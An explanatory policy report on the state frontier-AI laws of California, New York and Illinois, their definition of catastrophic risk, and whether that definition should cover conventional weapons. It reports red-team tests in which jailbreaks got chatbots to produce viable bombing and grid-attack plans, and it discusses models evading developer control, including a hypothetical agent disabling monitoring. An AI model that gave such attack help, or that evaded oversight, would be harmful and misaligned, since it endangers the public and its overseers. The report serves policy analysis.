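# Should state frontier AI laws cover conventional weapons or other harms of comparable severity?

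## What California, New York and Illinois count as catastrophic risk

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI, meaning the largest general-purpose AI models and the companies that train them. California and New York passed theirs in 2025 (New York rewrote its law in 2026), and Illinois passed its law in July 2026. Each law depends on its definition of "catastrophic risk", which specifies an amount of harm and a closed list of ways a model may help cause it. The list includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons but not firearms, explosives, missiles or armed drones.

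A legislature could change this by adding conventional weapons to the list. It could also add an open-ended category for other harms of comparable severity, as the stricter California bill SB 1047 would have done before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Whether any state should do either depends on what the current wording already covers, how much AI models add to the danger from conventional weapons, and whether the new wording would survive court challenges and be compatible with federal law.

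### The three statutes and the companies they reach

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first frontier AI safety law in the country, according to the law firm Goodwin's client alert *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

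New York passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025. The legislature then replaced the act's central article through bill S8828 (New York State Senate, 2026), and the new article takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the rewrite as a move towards California's model.

Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to any state law regulating AI developers. Pritzker said at the signing that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation, according to the Daily Herald.

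All three laws cover the same companies. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains one is a frontier developer. Most of the duties apply only to *large* frontier developers, which are those whose annual revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

### The harm threshold

California defines catastrophic risk in section 22757.11 of the Business and Professions Code, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the bill, reproduces the enacted wording. The definition requires a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer, by developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage and loss.

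Deaths and serious injuries count together, so an event that seriously injured 51 people and killed nobody would qualify. Property may be tangible or intangible, but a separate section excludes any fall in the value of equity, such as a crash in a company's share price. The harm must also arise from a single incident. If a model carried out a thousand unconnected thefts of $2 million each, the losses would total $2 billion but, on the natural reading, would not qualify.

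The threshold applies however the harm is caused, so an attack that killed 60 people would meet it whether the weapon was a truck bomb or a nerve agent. The next part of the definition narrows the scope by requiring that the incident involve a frontier model doing at least one of three things.

### The three routes

**Weapon assistance** means that the model provides "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon. A human may carry out the attack with the model's help. CounselStack's copy of the codified section defines "property" and "model weight" but not "weapon" or "expert-level".

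**Unsupervised cyberattack or crime.** This route covers a model that acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and whose conduct is a cyberattack or would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. It applies regardless of what weapon, if any, is involved.

**Evading control.** The model escapes the control of its developer or user. This category doesn't require a crime or a weapon, but the harm threshold still applies.

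These routes match the concerns in the California Legislature's findings, which include AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. When a person plans and directs a physical attack, the relevant route is ordinarily weapon assistance, which covers four classes of weapon. Courts must construe SB 53 liberally, which may bring borderline cases within a word such as "assistance", but a court could hardly add another class of weapon to the list.

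### The three exclusions

Even a risk that meets the threshold and follows a listed route may fall outside the definition.

The exclusion for public information applies to risks from model outputs that a person could find in substantially similar form in a source other than a foundation model, such as a textbook or website. "Foundation model" is the statutory term for a general-purpose model of any size, so information otherwise available only from a rival's chatbot does not qualify.

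The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, including lawful use of a model by the armed forces. In addition, California's act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. New York's S8828 has no such contract clause. These limits would apply to any new clause on weapons unless a legislature changed them.

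The remaining exclusion covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute. The main clause already requires a material contribution, so the exclusion adds little beyond making that requirement explicit for developers whose model is one component of a larger product.

The drafters added the public-information and federal exclusions late. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists both among the changes that narrowed the bill to meet its opponents' concerns. In the same amendments, the drafters merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk". The present definition is thus partly a compromise, and a proposal to widen it would reopen negotiations settled less than two years ago.

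### One definition in three states

New York's amended act repeats California's threshold, routes and exclusions word for word, except that it writes "fifty" where California has "50". The definition in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* differs from California's only in numbering, punctuation and how it writes sums of money. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats this similarity as evidence that a common model for state regulation is emerging. An amendment in only one state would end that uniformity and burden developers who now prepare one risk assessment for all three.

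California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in two places. The definition in section 22757.11 of the Business and Professions Code governs what developers publish and report, and the one in section 1107 of the Labor Code governs whistleblower protection. The Labor Code version refers to any foundation model of a frontier developer, including models below the computing threshold. If a bill added a new danger only to section 22757.11, a company would have to disclose its assessment of that danger, but an employee who warned of it could not rely on the protection for reporting a catastrophic risk. Illinois avoids this problem by using one definition for the whole act.

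### Conventional weapons, autonomous weapons and uplift

None of the three statutes mentions conventional weapons. In plain terms, a conventional weapon is any weapon that is not a CBRN weapon, such as a rifle, a pipe bomb, a cruise missile or a drone carrying a grenade. The category ranges from weapons sold in shops to weapons only armies own.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Some autonomous weapons are also conventional weapons. A drone that finds its own targets and drops explosives on them is both, while the same drone under a pilot's control is only conventional. A clause that named only autonomous weapons would therefore cover different attacks from one that named only conventional weapons.

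"Uplift" is how much a model adds to a person's ability to cause harm, beyond what other available sources would add. A model provides almost no uplift by repeating instructions that anyone can find in a library, but it may provide a lot by diagnosing why a particular device failed and explaining how to fix it. The statutes do not use the word, but their exclusion for public information and their requirement that assistance be "expert-level" rest on a similar comparison. Legislators would need to reconsider both provisions for conventional weapons, because a great deal of information about them is already public.

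### What the definition triggers

A risk that meets the definition triggers several duties. The central one requires each large frontier developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a document called a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer sets thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, mitigates the risks it finds, uses outside assessors and handles risks from its own internal use of a model. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. New York's wording is slightly more demanding because it requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" these matters, while California and Illinois require only a description of how it "approaches" them.

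Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. Smaller companies need to report only basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which third parties took part. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. The state keeps those summaries confidential.

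Two of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. These are harm that results when such a risk materialises, and deception by a model against its developer that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The other two are unauthorised access to a model's weights (its numerical parameters) and loss of control of a model. Either of these is reportable if it leads to death or bodily injury, regardless of the weapon involved or the number of victims.

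A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

The states differ mainly in deadlines, penalties and oversight.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | AGORA | New York State Senate | Illinois General Assembly |
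| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Incident reports due | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours after reasonable belief |
| Reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
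| Independent audit | None required | None required | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |

In all three states, a developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties in the table, and only large frontier developers are liable for them.

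### Why a wider definition would mean wider disclosure

If California added conventional weapons to the weapon-assistance route, a large developer would have to cover them in its framework, summarise any assessment of them when releasing a model, and report an attack that crossed the harm threshold with the model's material help. It would not have to achieve a particular test result, make its models refuse any category of question or hold a model back. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said SB 53 prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures and requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a company could meet the new duty with a fairly thin account of what it does.

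A developer can be penalized for breaking its own framework, so a company that promises there to withhold any model above a certain threshold has to keep that promise, although it decides what to promise. New York and Illinois also forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. That statement covers ownership, addresses and contact details, and changing the definition of catastrophic risk would not affect it.

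The value of the extra disclosure depends on whether anyone checks it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from an advocacy group, argues that enforcement in California will have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. From 2028, Illinois will also require an independent auditor to report each year on whether a large developer has substantially complied with the framework and transparency duties. The same added words would therefore probably have more effect in Illinois than in California.

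An earlier print of New York's 2025 bill, also from the New York State Senate, used the term "critical harm" and set the threshold at 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from one of two sources. The first was the creation or use of a CBRN weapon. The second was a model acting, with limited human intervention, in a way that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it, or that would amount to soliciting or aiding such a crime. This second category was broader than the four crimes now on the list, but the print named no conventional weapons and had no open-ended clause. The print also prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so adding a weapon to the definition would have extended that ban. The amended act contains no such ban.

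## Which conventional attacks the present definitions leave out

The present definition leaves out attacks in which a person uses a conventional weapon with a model's expert help. It already covers most attacks that a model carries out unsupervised. Six invented attacks show where the line runs:

1. Piloted drones: a person uses a model's expert help to arm several drones, flies them into a crowd and kills 60 people.
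2. Self-directed drones: a model controls the drones, chooses the targets and kills 60 people while nobody supervises it.
3. Substations: a group attacks the electricity grid with guns and explosives, following a model's plan, and does $1.2 billion of damage.
4. A new weapon: a person designs a weapon outside the CBRN classes with a model's help and seriously injures 80 people with it.
5. A US strike: the US military uses a model in a lawful strike that kills 60 people.
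6. An allied strike: an allied country's army kills 60 people after its officers approve targets that a model selected.

For each of the six attacks, the question is whether the developer would have had to treat the prospect of such an attack as a catastrophic risk. All six pass the harm threshold, assuming that the developer could foresee the attack, that the model contributed materially and that each attack is a single incident. The answer then depends on the routes and the exclusions.

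The results should be the same in all three states, since their definitions are nearly identical. Each state's criminal law determines the meaning of words such as "murder". Differences between those laws might change the result in a marginal case, but are unlikely to in one with 60 deliberate killings.

### A person flies the drones

The piloted-drone attack nearly qualifies under the weapon-assistance route, since the model gave expert-level help and arming a drone is a way of creating a weapon. It falls short only because an armed drone is not a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

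The unsupervised-crime provision requires both a listed crime and a lack of meaningful human oversight. The first requirement may be met even though the model only gave advice. Under ordinary rules of complicity, a person who knowingly helps a murderer can be guilty of murder too, so a court might decide that a human adviser in the model's place would have committed murder.

The oversight element is much harder to satisfy, because the pilot asked the questions, judged the answers and flew the drones. The statute refers to "human" oversight without limiting it to the developer's staff, so the pilot's oversight can count. A lawyer might argue that the model gave its advice unsupervised because nobody at the developer watched the conversation, but on that reading almost every answer from a chatbot would be unsupervised conduct.

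The wording of earlier bills fit this attack better. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the vetoed SB 1047, required only that the model act with "limited" human oversight. Its list of crimes also expressly included "the solicitation or aiding and abetting" of a crime. New York's 2025 act, before it was replaced, had a similar phrase. IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, a news report from an association of privacy professionals, interpreted that act as covering models that "could help a person commit a foreseeable crime".

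That reading is generous, because New York's text also required the model to act with "no meaningful human intervention". *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes another clause that limited when a developer would be held responsible for harm "inflicted by an intervening human actor". In any case, 60 deaths would have been below the 2025 act's threshold of 100. The present definition has no wording on aiding and abetting.

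The legislature narrowed SB 53 on this point before passing it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis for a 16 July 2025 hearing, described a version that covered a model able to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The enacted version covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out unsupervised. A person who directs a cyberattack with a model's help is therefore outside the definition, as the drone pilot is. The only human-directed attacks still on the list are those with CBRN weapons.

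### A model flies the drones

When the model chooses the targets and attacks them without supervision, the provision on unsupervised crime applies whatever the weapon, because the killings would be murder if a human had committed them.

One objection is that murder requires a guilty state of mind, which a model may not have. A reader commenting on *RTFB the RAISE Act* raised this about New York's earlier wording and observed that the bill seemed designed to avoid the problem. Under the present text, as under the earlier one, the test is what crime the conduct would be "if the conduct had been committed by a human", so a court can assess the killings without deciding whether the model intended anything.

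A defendant could also point out that somebody must have launched the drones. If that counted as meaningful intervention, the route would cover almost nothing, since a person starts nearly every model. Meaningful intervention is better read as intervention in the conduct that makes up the crime, which here is choosing the victims and attacking them. The case is harder if a person names the victims and leaves the rest to the model, because choosing whom to kill is a large part of a murder.

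Many arrangements fall between the two drone attacks. For example, an attacker might let the model select targets but watch a video feed, ready to call the drones back. The statute requires "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", so any one of the three, if meaningful, takes the conduct outside the route. The wording doesn't require the supervisor to be well-intentioned. Oddly, an attack therefore falls more clearly outside the definition when the attacker supervises the model more closely.

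The attack must also involve a frontier model, and many autonomous weapons do not use one. A September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that lethal autonomous weapons are typically narrow AI systems developed specifically for that purpose. If a small targeting program flew the drones, the definition would not cover the attack, however little supervision the program had. If a person had used a frontier model to write that program, the model would again have only assisted a human attacker.

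The exclusion for public information applies to risks from information that a model outputs. When a frontier model flies the drones, the danger comes from the model's actions, so the exclusion does not help the developer.

### Guns and explosives at substations

The substation attack meets the property damage threshold if the $1.2 billion consists of damage to or loss of property. Destroyed transformers plainly count, but trade that businesses lost during the blackout may not. The July 2025 version of SB 53 referred to damage to "rights in money or property", which might have made such losses easier to include.

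The definitions may also leave out attacks spread over time. Several teams striking on one night under one plan would probably count as a single incident. But if the same group spread its attacks over two months, the developer could argue that no single incident caused more than $1 billion of damage. The July version avoided this problem by covering a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but the enacted text covers only a "single incident".

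The definitions don't cover this attack even if it meets the threshold, because guns and explosives are not CBRN weapons, people directed and carried out the attack, and the model stayed under its user's control.

This attack also shows a gap in the coverage of unsupervised conduct. Suppose a model planned the attack and sent armed drones against unstaffed substations without human supervision. Destroying equipment is not murder, assault, extortion or theft. It is also not a cyberattack, in the ordinary sense, if explosives cause the damage. Unless the model was also evading control, the attack would fall outside the definition. SB 1047 would have handled this case differently, because its crime route covered property damage from any crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

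Small changes to the facts can bring the attack within the definitions. If the unsupervised model demanded a ransom for sparing the grid, its conduct could be extortion. If it disabled the substations through their control software, that would be a cyberattack. If people shot at transformers while an unsupervised model hacked the control room, the definitions would arguably cover all the damage, because the harm must arise from a single incident "involving" the listed conduct, but the text does not require that conduct to cause all the loss.

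### A weapon of a new kind

The person who designs a new weapon with a model's help seriously injures 80 people, which passes the threshold. The model contributed to the creation of a weapon, as the weapon-assistance route requires, but that route does not cover conventional weapons. As with the piloted drones, the other two routes do not apply because the person directed the work and used the weapon, and the model did not escape anyone's control.

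California's act does not define any of the four classes of weapon it lists, so there is some room to argue about whether a weapon belongs to one. A court would probably read "radiological" in its ordinary sense, which covers weapons that spread radioactive material, though a lawyer might argue that a microwave weapon also qualifies because it emits radiation. A lawyer would have a much stronger case for calling a device a chemical weapon if it injured people by releasing a toxic substance, however new its design.

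The drafters' reasoning fits this attack better than their wording does. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in its September analysis that each route is a capability that would have required expert-level knowledge before frontier models existed. Designing a working weapon of an unfamiliar kind would normally require such knowledge too.

### Two military strikes

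The lawful US strike is the only one of the six attacks that an exclusion removes outright, because it is lawful federal activity. Even without that exclusion, the strike would probably fall outside the definitions. If officers approved the targets, the model was not unsupervised, and even if nobody approved them, a lawful killing in war is not murder.

That exclusion does not apply to the allied strike, because an allied army is not part of the federal government. The definitions still leave the strike out because it did not happen in any of the ways they list. The army did not use a CBRN weapon, the model did not evade control, and officers approved the targets beforehand.

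Someone could argue that an allied strike lacked "meaningful" human oversight if an officer approved a long list of targets after only a few seconds on each. To fall under the provision for unsupervised crime, however, the killings would also have to amount to murder if a human had committed them, and killings that comply with the laws of war generally do not.

### Could "evading control" cover misuse?

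One reading would close much of the gap without an amendment. Developers forbid users to plan attacks and train their models to refuse such requests. If the drone pilot tricks the model into helping anyway, which is known as jailbreaking, the model has done what its developer tried to prevent. The route covers evading the control of the developer *or* the user, so it might seem to apply even though the model obeyed the pilot. California's rule that courts must construe SB 53 liberally slightly strengthens this argument.

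The wording counts against including jailbreaks, because the incident must involve a frontier model itself "evading" control. In a jailbreak, the user gets around the developer's safeguards and the model complies with the user.

The reading would also make the weapon-assistance route largely redundant. Developers try to stop their models from helping with CBRN weapons too, so a successful request for such help would already count as evading control. Courts generally avoid interpretations that leave part of a statute without effect. It would also be strange for the legislature to limit weapon assistance to four classes and then cover every other weapon through a clause that does not mention weapons.

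Misuse and evasion are separate risks in the legislative record. The July version of SB 53 required developers to test for risks from "malfunctions, misuse, and foundation models evading the control" of the developer or user, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee's September analysis again distinguished risks from "misuse or model evasion". It also classed biological and chemical attacks as malicious use, and loss of control as a malfunction. The California Legislature had made a similar distinction in SB 1047, which listed a model acting "other than at the request of a user" separately from unauthorised use of a model.

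The reading holds in a narrower set of cases. Suppose a person asks a model to plan an attack, and the model, working as an agent, disables the developer's monitoring to finish the task. The model has then evaded the developer's control, even though it is serving its user. This overlap between misuse and evasion does not extend to a model that simply answers a forbidden question.

### Help that anyone could have found

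If the model in the piloted-drone attack repeated instructions from a published manual, the exclusion for public information would apply, because the pilot could have read the manual instead. The attack already falls outside the definition because no route covers it, and the exclusion would keep it out even if one did.

If the attack used a chemical weapon instead of drones, the exclusion could determine whether the risk counts. The weapon would be on the list, so the route would apply if the model gave expert-level help. But the risk would still not count if the model only provided information already in the manual.

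The exclusion would apply less clearly to most help from a model than to a copied page. A model might combine facts from twenty public sources into a plan suited to one person and their budget. Each fact is public, but the plan may not be available anywhere in a "substantially similar form". In September 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made a similar distinction between a search engine, which might direct someone to information about deadly pathogens, and a model that combines the information and guides the user through making one. The exclusion is even less likely to cover help with a fault in the user's own device, since no manual describes that device.

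SB 1047 excluded information "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person", so a developer might not have been able to rely on an obscure technical report in a foreign archive. SB 53 excludes information that is publicly accessible in a similar form, whether or not an ordinary person could reasonably access it. A developer can therefore rely on more obscure sources than under SB 1047, but must show a closer match between the source and the model's answer.

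### Where the gap lies

The main gap is conventional violence that people direct with expert help from a model. This gap covers the piloted drones, the substations, the new weapon and the allied strike, although a legislature might well not want to treat a military ally like a criminal. The remaining gaps, which are smaller, are unsupervised physical destruction that involves none of the listed crimes and weapons that run on narrow AI systems.

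The gap also has practical consequences after an attack. The California committee wrote in its September analysis that a developer must immediately notify law enforcement if, for example, it discovers that its model helped develop a bioweapon. A developer that discovered its model had helped arm the drones would ordinarily have no such duty under these acts, unless the pilot had used a stolen copy of the model.

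| Test attack | Weapon assistance | Unsupervised cyberattack or crime | Evading control | Exclusion | Result under present law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Piloted drones, 60 dead | No: not a CBRN weapon | No: a person directs the attack | No | None | Outside |
| 1, varied: the model's help was public | No: not a CBRN weapon | No: a person directs the attack | No | Public information | Outside, for two reasons |
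| 2. Self-directed drones, 60 dead | No: not a CBRN weapon | **Yes: murder, if a human had done it** | Only if the model escaped control | None | **Covered**, if a frontier model chose and attacked the targets |
| 3. Substations, $1.2 billion damage | No: not a CBRN weapon | No: people direct the attack | No | None | Outside |
| 4. New weapon, 80 seriously injured | No: outside the four classes | No: a person directs the attack | No | None | Outside |
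| 5. Lawful US strike, 60 dead | No: not a CBRN weapon | No: a lawful killing is not murder | No | Lawful federal activity | Excluded |
| 6. Allied strike, 60 dead | No: not a CBRN weapon | No: officers approve the targets | No | None | Outside |

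## How much AI models add to the danger of conventional weapons

The gap in the present definitions matters much only if conventional weapons can do enough harm to cross the threshold and AI models give attackers real help with them. Conventional weapons have already crossed it without AI. The evidence that models help attackers is newer and weaker. It consists of a few attacks in which the attacker consulted a chatbot, interviews with militants, and tests in which investigators obtained attack plans from commercial systems. No attack that authorities have publicly linked to a chatbot appears to have crossed the threshold.

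### Conventional attacks above the threshold

A truck bomb in Oklahoma City killed 168 people in 1995, more than three times the number the definitions require. It was the deadliest homegrown attack in US history, according to *Man charged over US fertility clinic bombing*, a Kyabram Free Press report on a more recent attack. In 2017, a man firing rifles from a Las Vegas hotel window into a concert crowd killed 60 people, including two who died of their wounds years later, and wounded hundreds more.

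Cheap drones can do damage on the scale of the property threshold when their targets are expensive and exposed. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service smuggled small attack drones into Russia on lorries and launched them at bombers parked on air bases. It claimed to have hit 41 aircraft and caused about $7 billion of damage, while American officials put the number of aircraft hit at around 20. Even if the service overstated the loss sevenfold, the damage would have been about $1 billion. A wartime strike like this would fall outside the definitions for the same reasons as the allied strike among the test attacks.

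The Oklahoma City and Las Vegas attacks happened before today's chatbots existed, and an intelligence agency carried out Ukraine's attack. These attacks show that conventional weapons can cause harm on the scale that frontier AI laws address, but they aren't evidence that a model would make such attacks more common.

California also lowered the threshold while SB 53 was moving through the legislature. The July 2025 version required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and the enacted law requires more than 50. A law concerned only with pandemics and nuclear explosions would not need so low a threshold. One man with rifles can kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, so the size of the harm can't by itself explain why the law lists only CBRN weapons.

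### Attackers who consulted chatbots

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, an Army Green Beret, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck just before it exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Police said he had used ChatGPT to search for information on explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, according to Fortune's *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT to plan* (2025). The local sheriff said he also looked into how much explosive he would need and how to buy a phone without identifying himself, according to CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*. The explosion slightly injured seven people and did almost no damage to the hotel.

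A special forces soldier used ChatGPT in planning the Cybertruck explosion in Las Vegas. The Media Line's *Las Vegas Cybertruck Explosion Linked to Suspect's Use of ChatGPT* described it as the first known US case of someone using AI to build an explosive device. The sheriff called the use of AI a "game changer", but the result hardly supports him. Even with the soldier's training, the blast came from petrol canisters and fireworks and did not seriously hurt anyone else. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said the chatbot had given information already public on the internet, along with warnings. Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025) reported that experts disagreed about whether ChatGPT's part in the plan was a reason for concern.

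The Palm Springs bombing of 17 May 2025 did more damage. Guy Bartkus drove a car bomb to a fertility clinic, and the explosion killed him and destroyed the building. Months earlier, he had used an AI chat application to research how to make powerful explosions with ammonium nitrate and fuel, according to the Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*. The Long Beach Post's *Washington man allegedly motivated by anti-life ideology charged with helping Palm Springs bomber* reported that four bystanders were hospitalized and later released.

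Besides using the chatbot, Bartkus allegedly had help from another man, Daniel Park. Prosecutors alleged that Park shipped him about 180 pounds of ammonium nitrate, paid for 90 pounds more and spent two weeks at his house, where the pair ran "experiments" in the garage. The Kyabram Free Press reported that investigators who searched Park's home found a handwritten recipe similar to that of the Oklahoma City bomb. Park's alleged role makes it hard to tell what the chatbot added.

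Two shootings also involved ChatGPT. According to Mother Jones' *The chilling role of ChatGPT in mass shootings and other violence* (2026), the man accused of the April 2025 attack at Florida State University used it extensively, and the evidence includes requests for tactical advice as he carried out the attack. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's automated systems had flagged the killer's account eight months earlier for describing scenarios involving gun violence. Staff debated whether to tell the police, but the company's leaders decided the risk was not "credible and imminent" and banned the account instead.

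| Attack | What the attacker reportedly used the chatbot for | Known deaths and injuries | Dead or seriously injured (threshold: 51) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | Targets, amount of explosive, buying fireworks | Attacker dead, seven minor injuries | 1, counting the attacker |
| Florida State University, April 2025 | Tactical advice | Two dead, six injured | At most 8 |
| Palm Springs, May 2025 | Making powerful explosives | Attacker dead, four bystanders in hospital | About 5, counting the attacker |
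| Tumbler Ridge, February 2026 | Describing scenarios of gun violence | Eight victims and the attacker dead, one child gravely wounded, dozens hurt or traumatised | At least 10, counting the attacker; severity of the other injuries unclear |

None of these attacks came near $1 billion in property damage either. Most are also poor examples of a chatbot giving expert help. A shop assistant could have answered some of Livelsberger's questions. In the public account of Tumbler Ridge, a user described violence to a chatbot, with no sign that the chatbot taught the user anything about weapons. That case raises the question of when a company should call the police, which a wider definition of catastrophic risk would not answer.

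Several specialists who assess threats of violence told Mother Jones that chatbots can speed up violent thinking as well as planning, and that technical answers give a would-be attacker a feeling of power. Another cautioned that individual cases don't prove that the technology alone causes violence, because a shooter's motives usually have many sources. If encouragement is the main harm, adding conventional weapons to a provision that requires "expert-level assistance" would leave most of that harm uncovered.

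The number of cases is growing. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, has identified at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. ICCT's *"Tell me how to make a bomb": Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026) opens with one of the latest, in which police arrested a Montreal teenager in August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack. The increase is weaker evidence that AI adds to the danger than it seems, because attackers, like other people, are replacing search engines with chatbots, and investigators now know to look for the records.

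### Militants who already have explosives

The best evidence that AI has actually made militants more capable comes from a University of Cambridge research project that interviewed Boko Haram members. According to ICCT, the militants described using chatbots to make their explosive devices more powerful and to improve their tactical and technical skills. The project also found that jihadi groups were giving their regional affiliates training and guidelines on generative AI.

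These men already had explosives, experience and targets, and they still found the chatbots useful, which makes their case quite different from Livelsberger's or Bartkus's. But the interviews record only what the militants believed about their own methods. Nobody compared the devices they made before and after they started using chatbots, and a group enthusiastic about a new tool may overrate it.

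The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* quotes the researcher, Juelich, as writing that Boko Haram's use of AI "remains conventional" but should be a warning about terrorists seeking help with chemical and biological weapons. A legislator could instead read the finding as a warning about conventional weapons, because militants say they already use AI with them and the state definitions omit them.

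### What investigators obtained from chatbots

The most detailed test is described in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and investigates for Congress. In spring 2026, GAO staff covertly prompted the four most used platforms (Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini). They randomly assigned two platforms to a scenario about a mass-casualty bombing and two to one about an attack on the electricity grid.

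In the bombing scenario, both platforms suggested a vehicle bomb and gave an exact date and time. One chose a specific hotel and the other a specific convention centre. In the grid scenario, one platform suggested a drone and the other firearms, and both identified particular substations. The firearms plan closely resembles the test attack on a substation, which no route in the current definitions covers.

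Each plan took less than 12 hours to produce. Scripps News reported in *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* that both platforms in the bombing scenario refused at first, and that one in the grid scenario initially refused to explain how to acquire the materials but eventually did. GAO's staff got past all the safeguards with common techniques.

They then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test, per GAO* describes an interview in which GAO's Kevin Walsh said the experts confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would have an impact. However, the grid attack could cause far less than $1 billion in damage, and a bomb that detonates could kill fewer than 50 people.

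MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reported that GAO agreed with Anthropic, the maker of Claude, that the trials were too few for statistical significance and did not support comparisons between platforms. The investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience when they assembled the plans, and OpenAI asked GAO to clarify where the details had come from. This matters for measuring uplift, since a good plan may be due to the chatbot, the investigator's skill or both.

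In December 2025, researchers from CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit watchdog, tested ten chatbots by posing as 13-year-old boys planning violence. Eight of the ten assisted in more than half of their responses, with advice on matters such as targets and weapons, according to The Star's *Study says AI chatbots help plot attacks* (2026). Insurance Business' *Most AI chatbots aid in planning violent attacks* reports that the researchers ran 18 scenarios and analysed 720 responses. ChatGPT helped in 61% of cases and, when asked about attacks on synagogues, advised on the most lethal type of shrapnel, according to the Irish Examiner's *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'*.

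Tech Against Terrorism, a watchdog supported by the United Nations counter-terrorism directorate, ran the other test. It sent more than 2,300 requests, based on real terrorist uses, to 27 models. The German broadcaster DW reported that 32% of the requests produced "genuinely usable" information. ICCT says a third of the *models* gave helpful responses, which would be a different finding.

These two tests show that safeguards often fail and that users can sometimes get past them without much cunning, but they don't show how much the answers would help an attacker. One chatbot gave advice on hunting rifles to a user asking about political assassinations, but that advice is also available in any gun shop.

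### The missing comparison

A proper test of uplift would give the same planning task to two groups of similar people, one with a frontier model and one with only a search engine and a library. Experts would then score the plans without knowing which group wrote them, and the difference between the groups' scores would be the uplift. Nobody appears to have published such a trial for explosives, armed drones, targeting or the design of conventional weapons.

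The same weakness affects some of the evidence for weapons already on the list. In its September 2025 analysis of SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited a classroom exercise at MIT to support its concern about biological weapons. Within an hour, students had bypassed chatbots' safeguards and used the chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens and generate protocols for making them. The committee mentioned no comparison group, and the exercise resembles GAO's test in most other respects, though GAO also had experts check whether the plans would work.

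A legislature that accepts the classroom exercise as a reason to cover biological weapons can't fairly dismiss GAO's test over its method. It needs another reason to treat conventional weapons differently, such as how much people already know about them or how much worse the worst biological attack could be.

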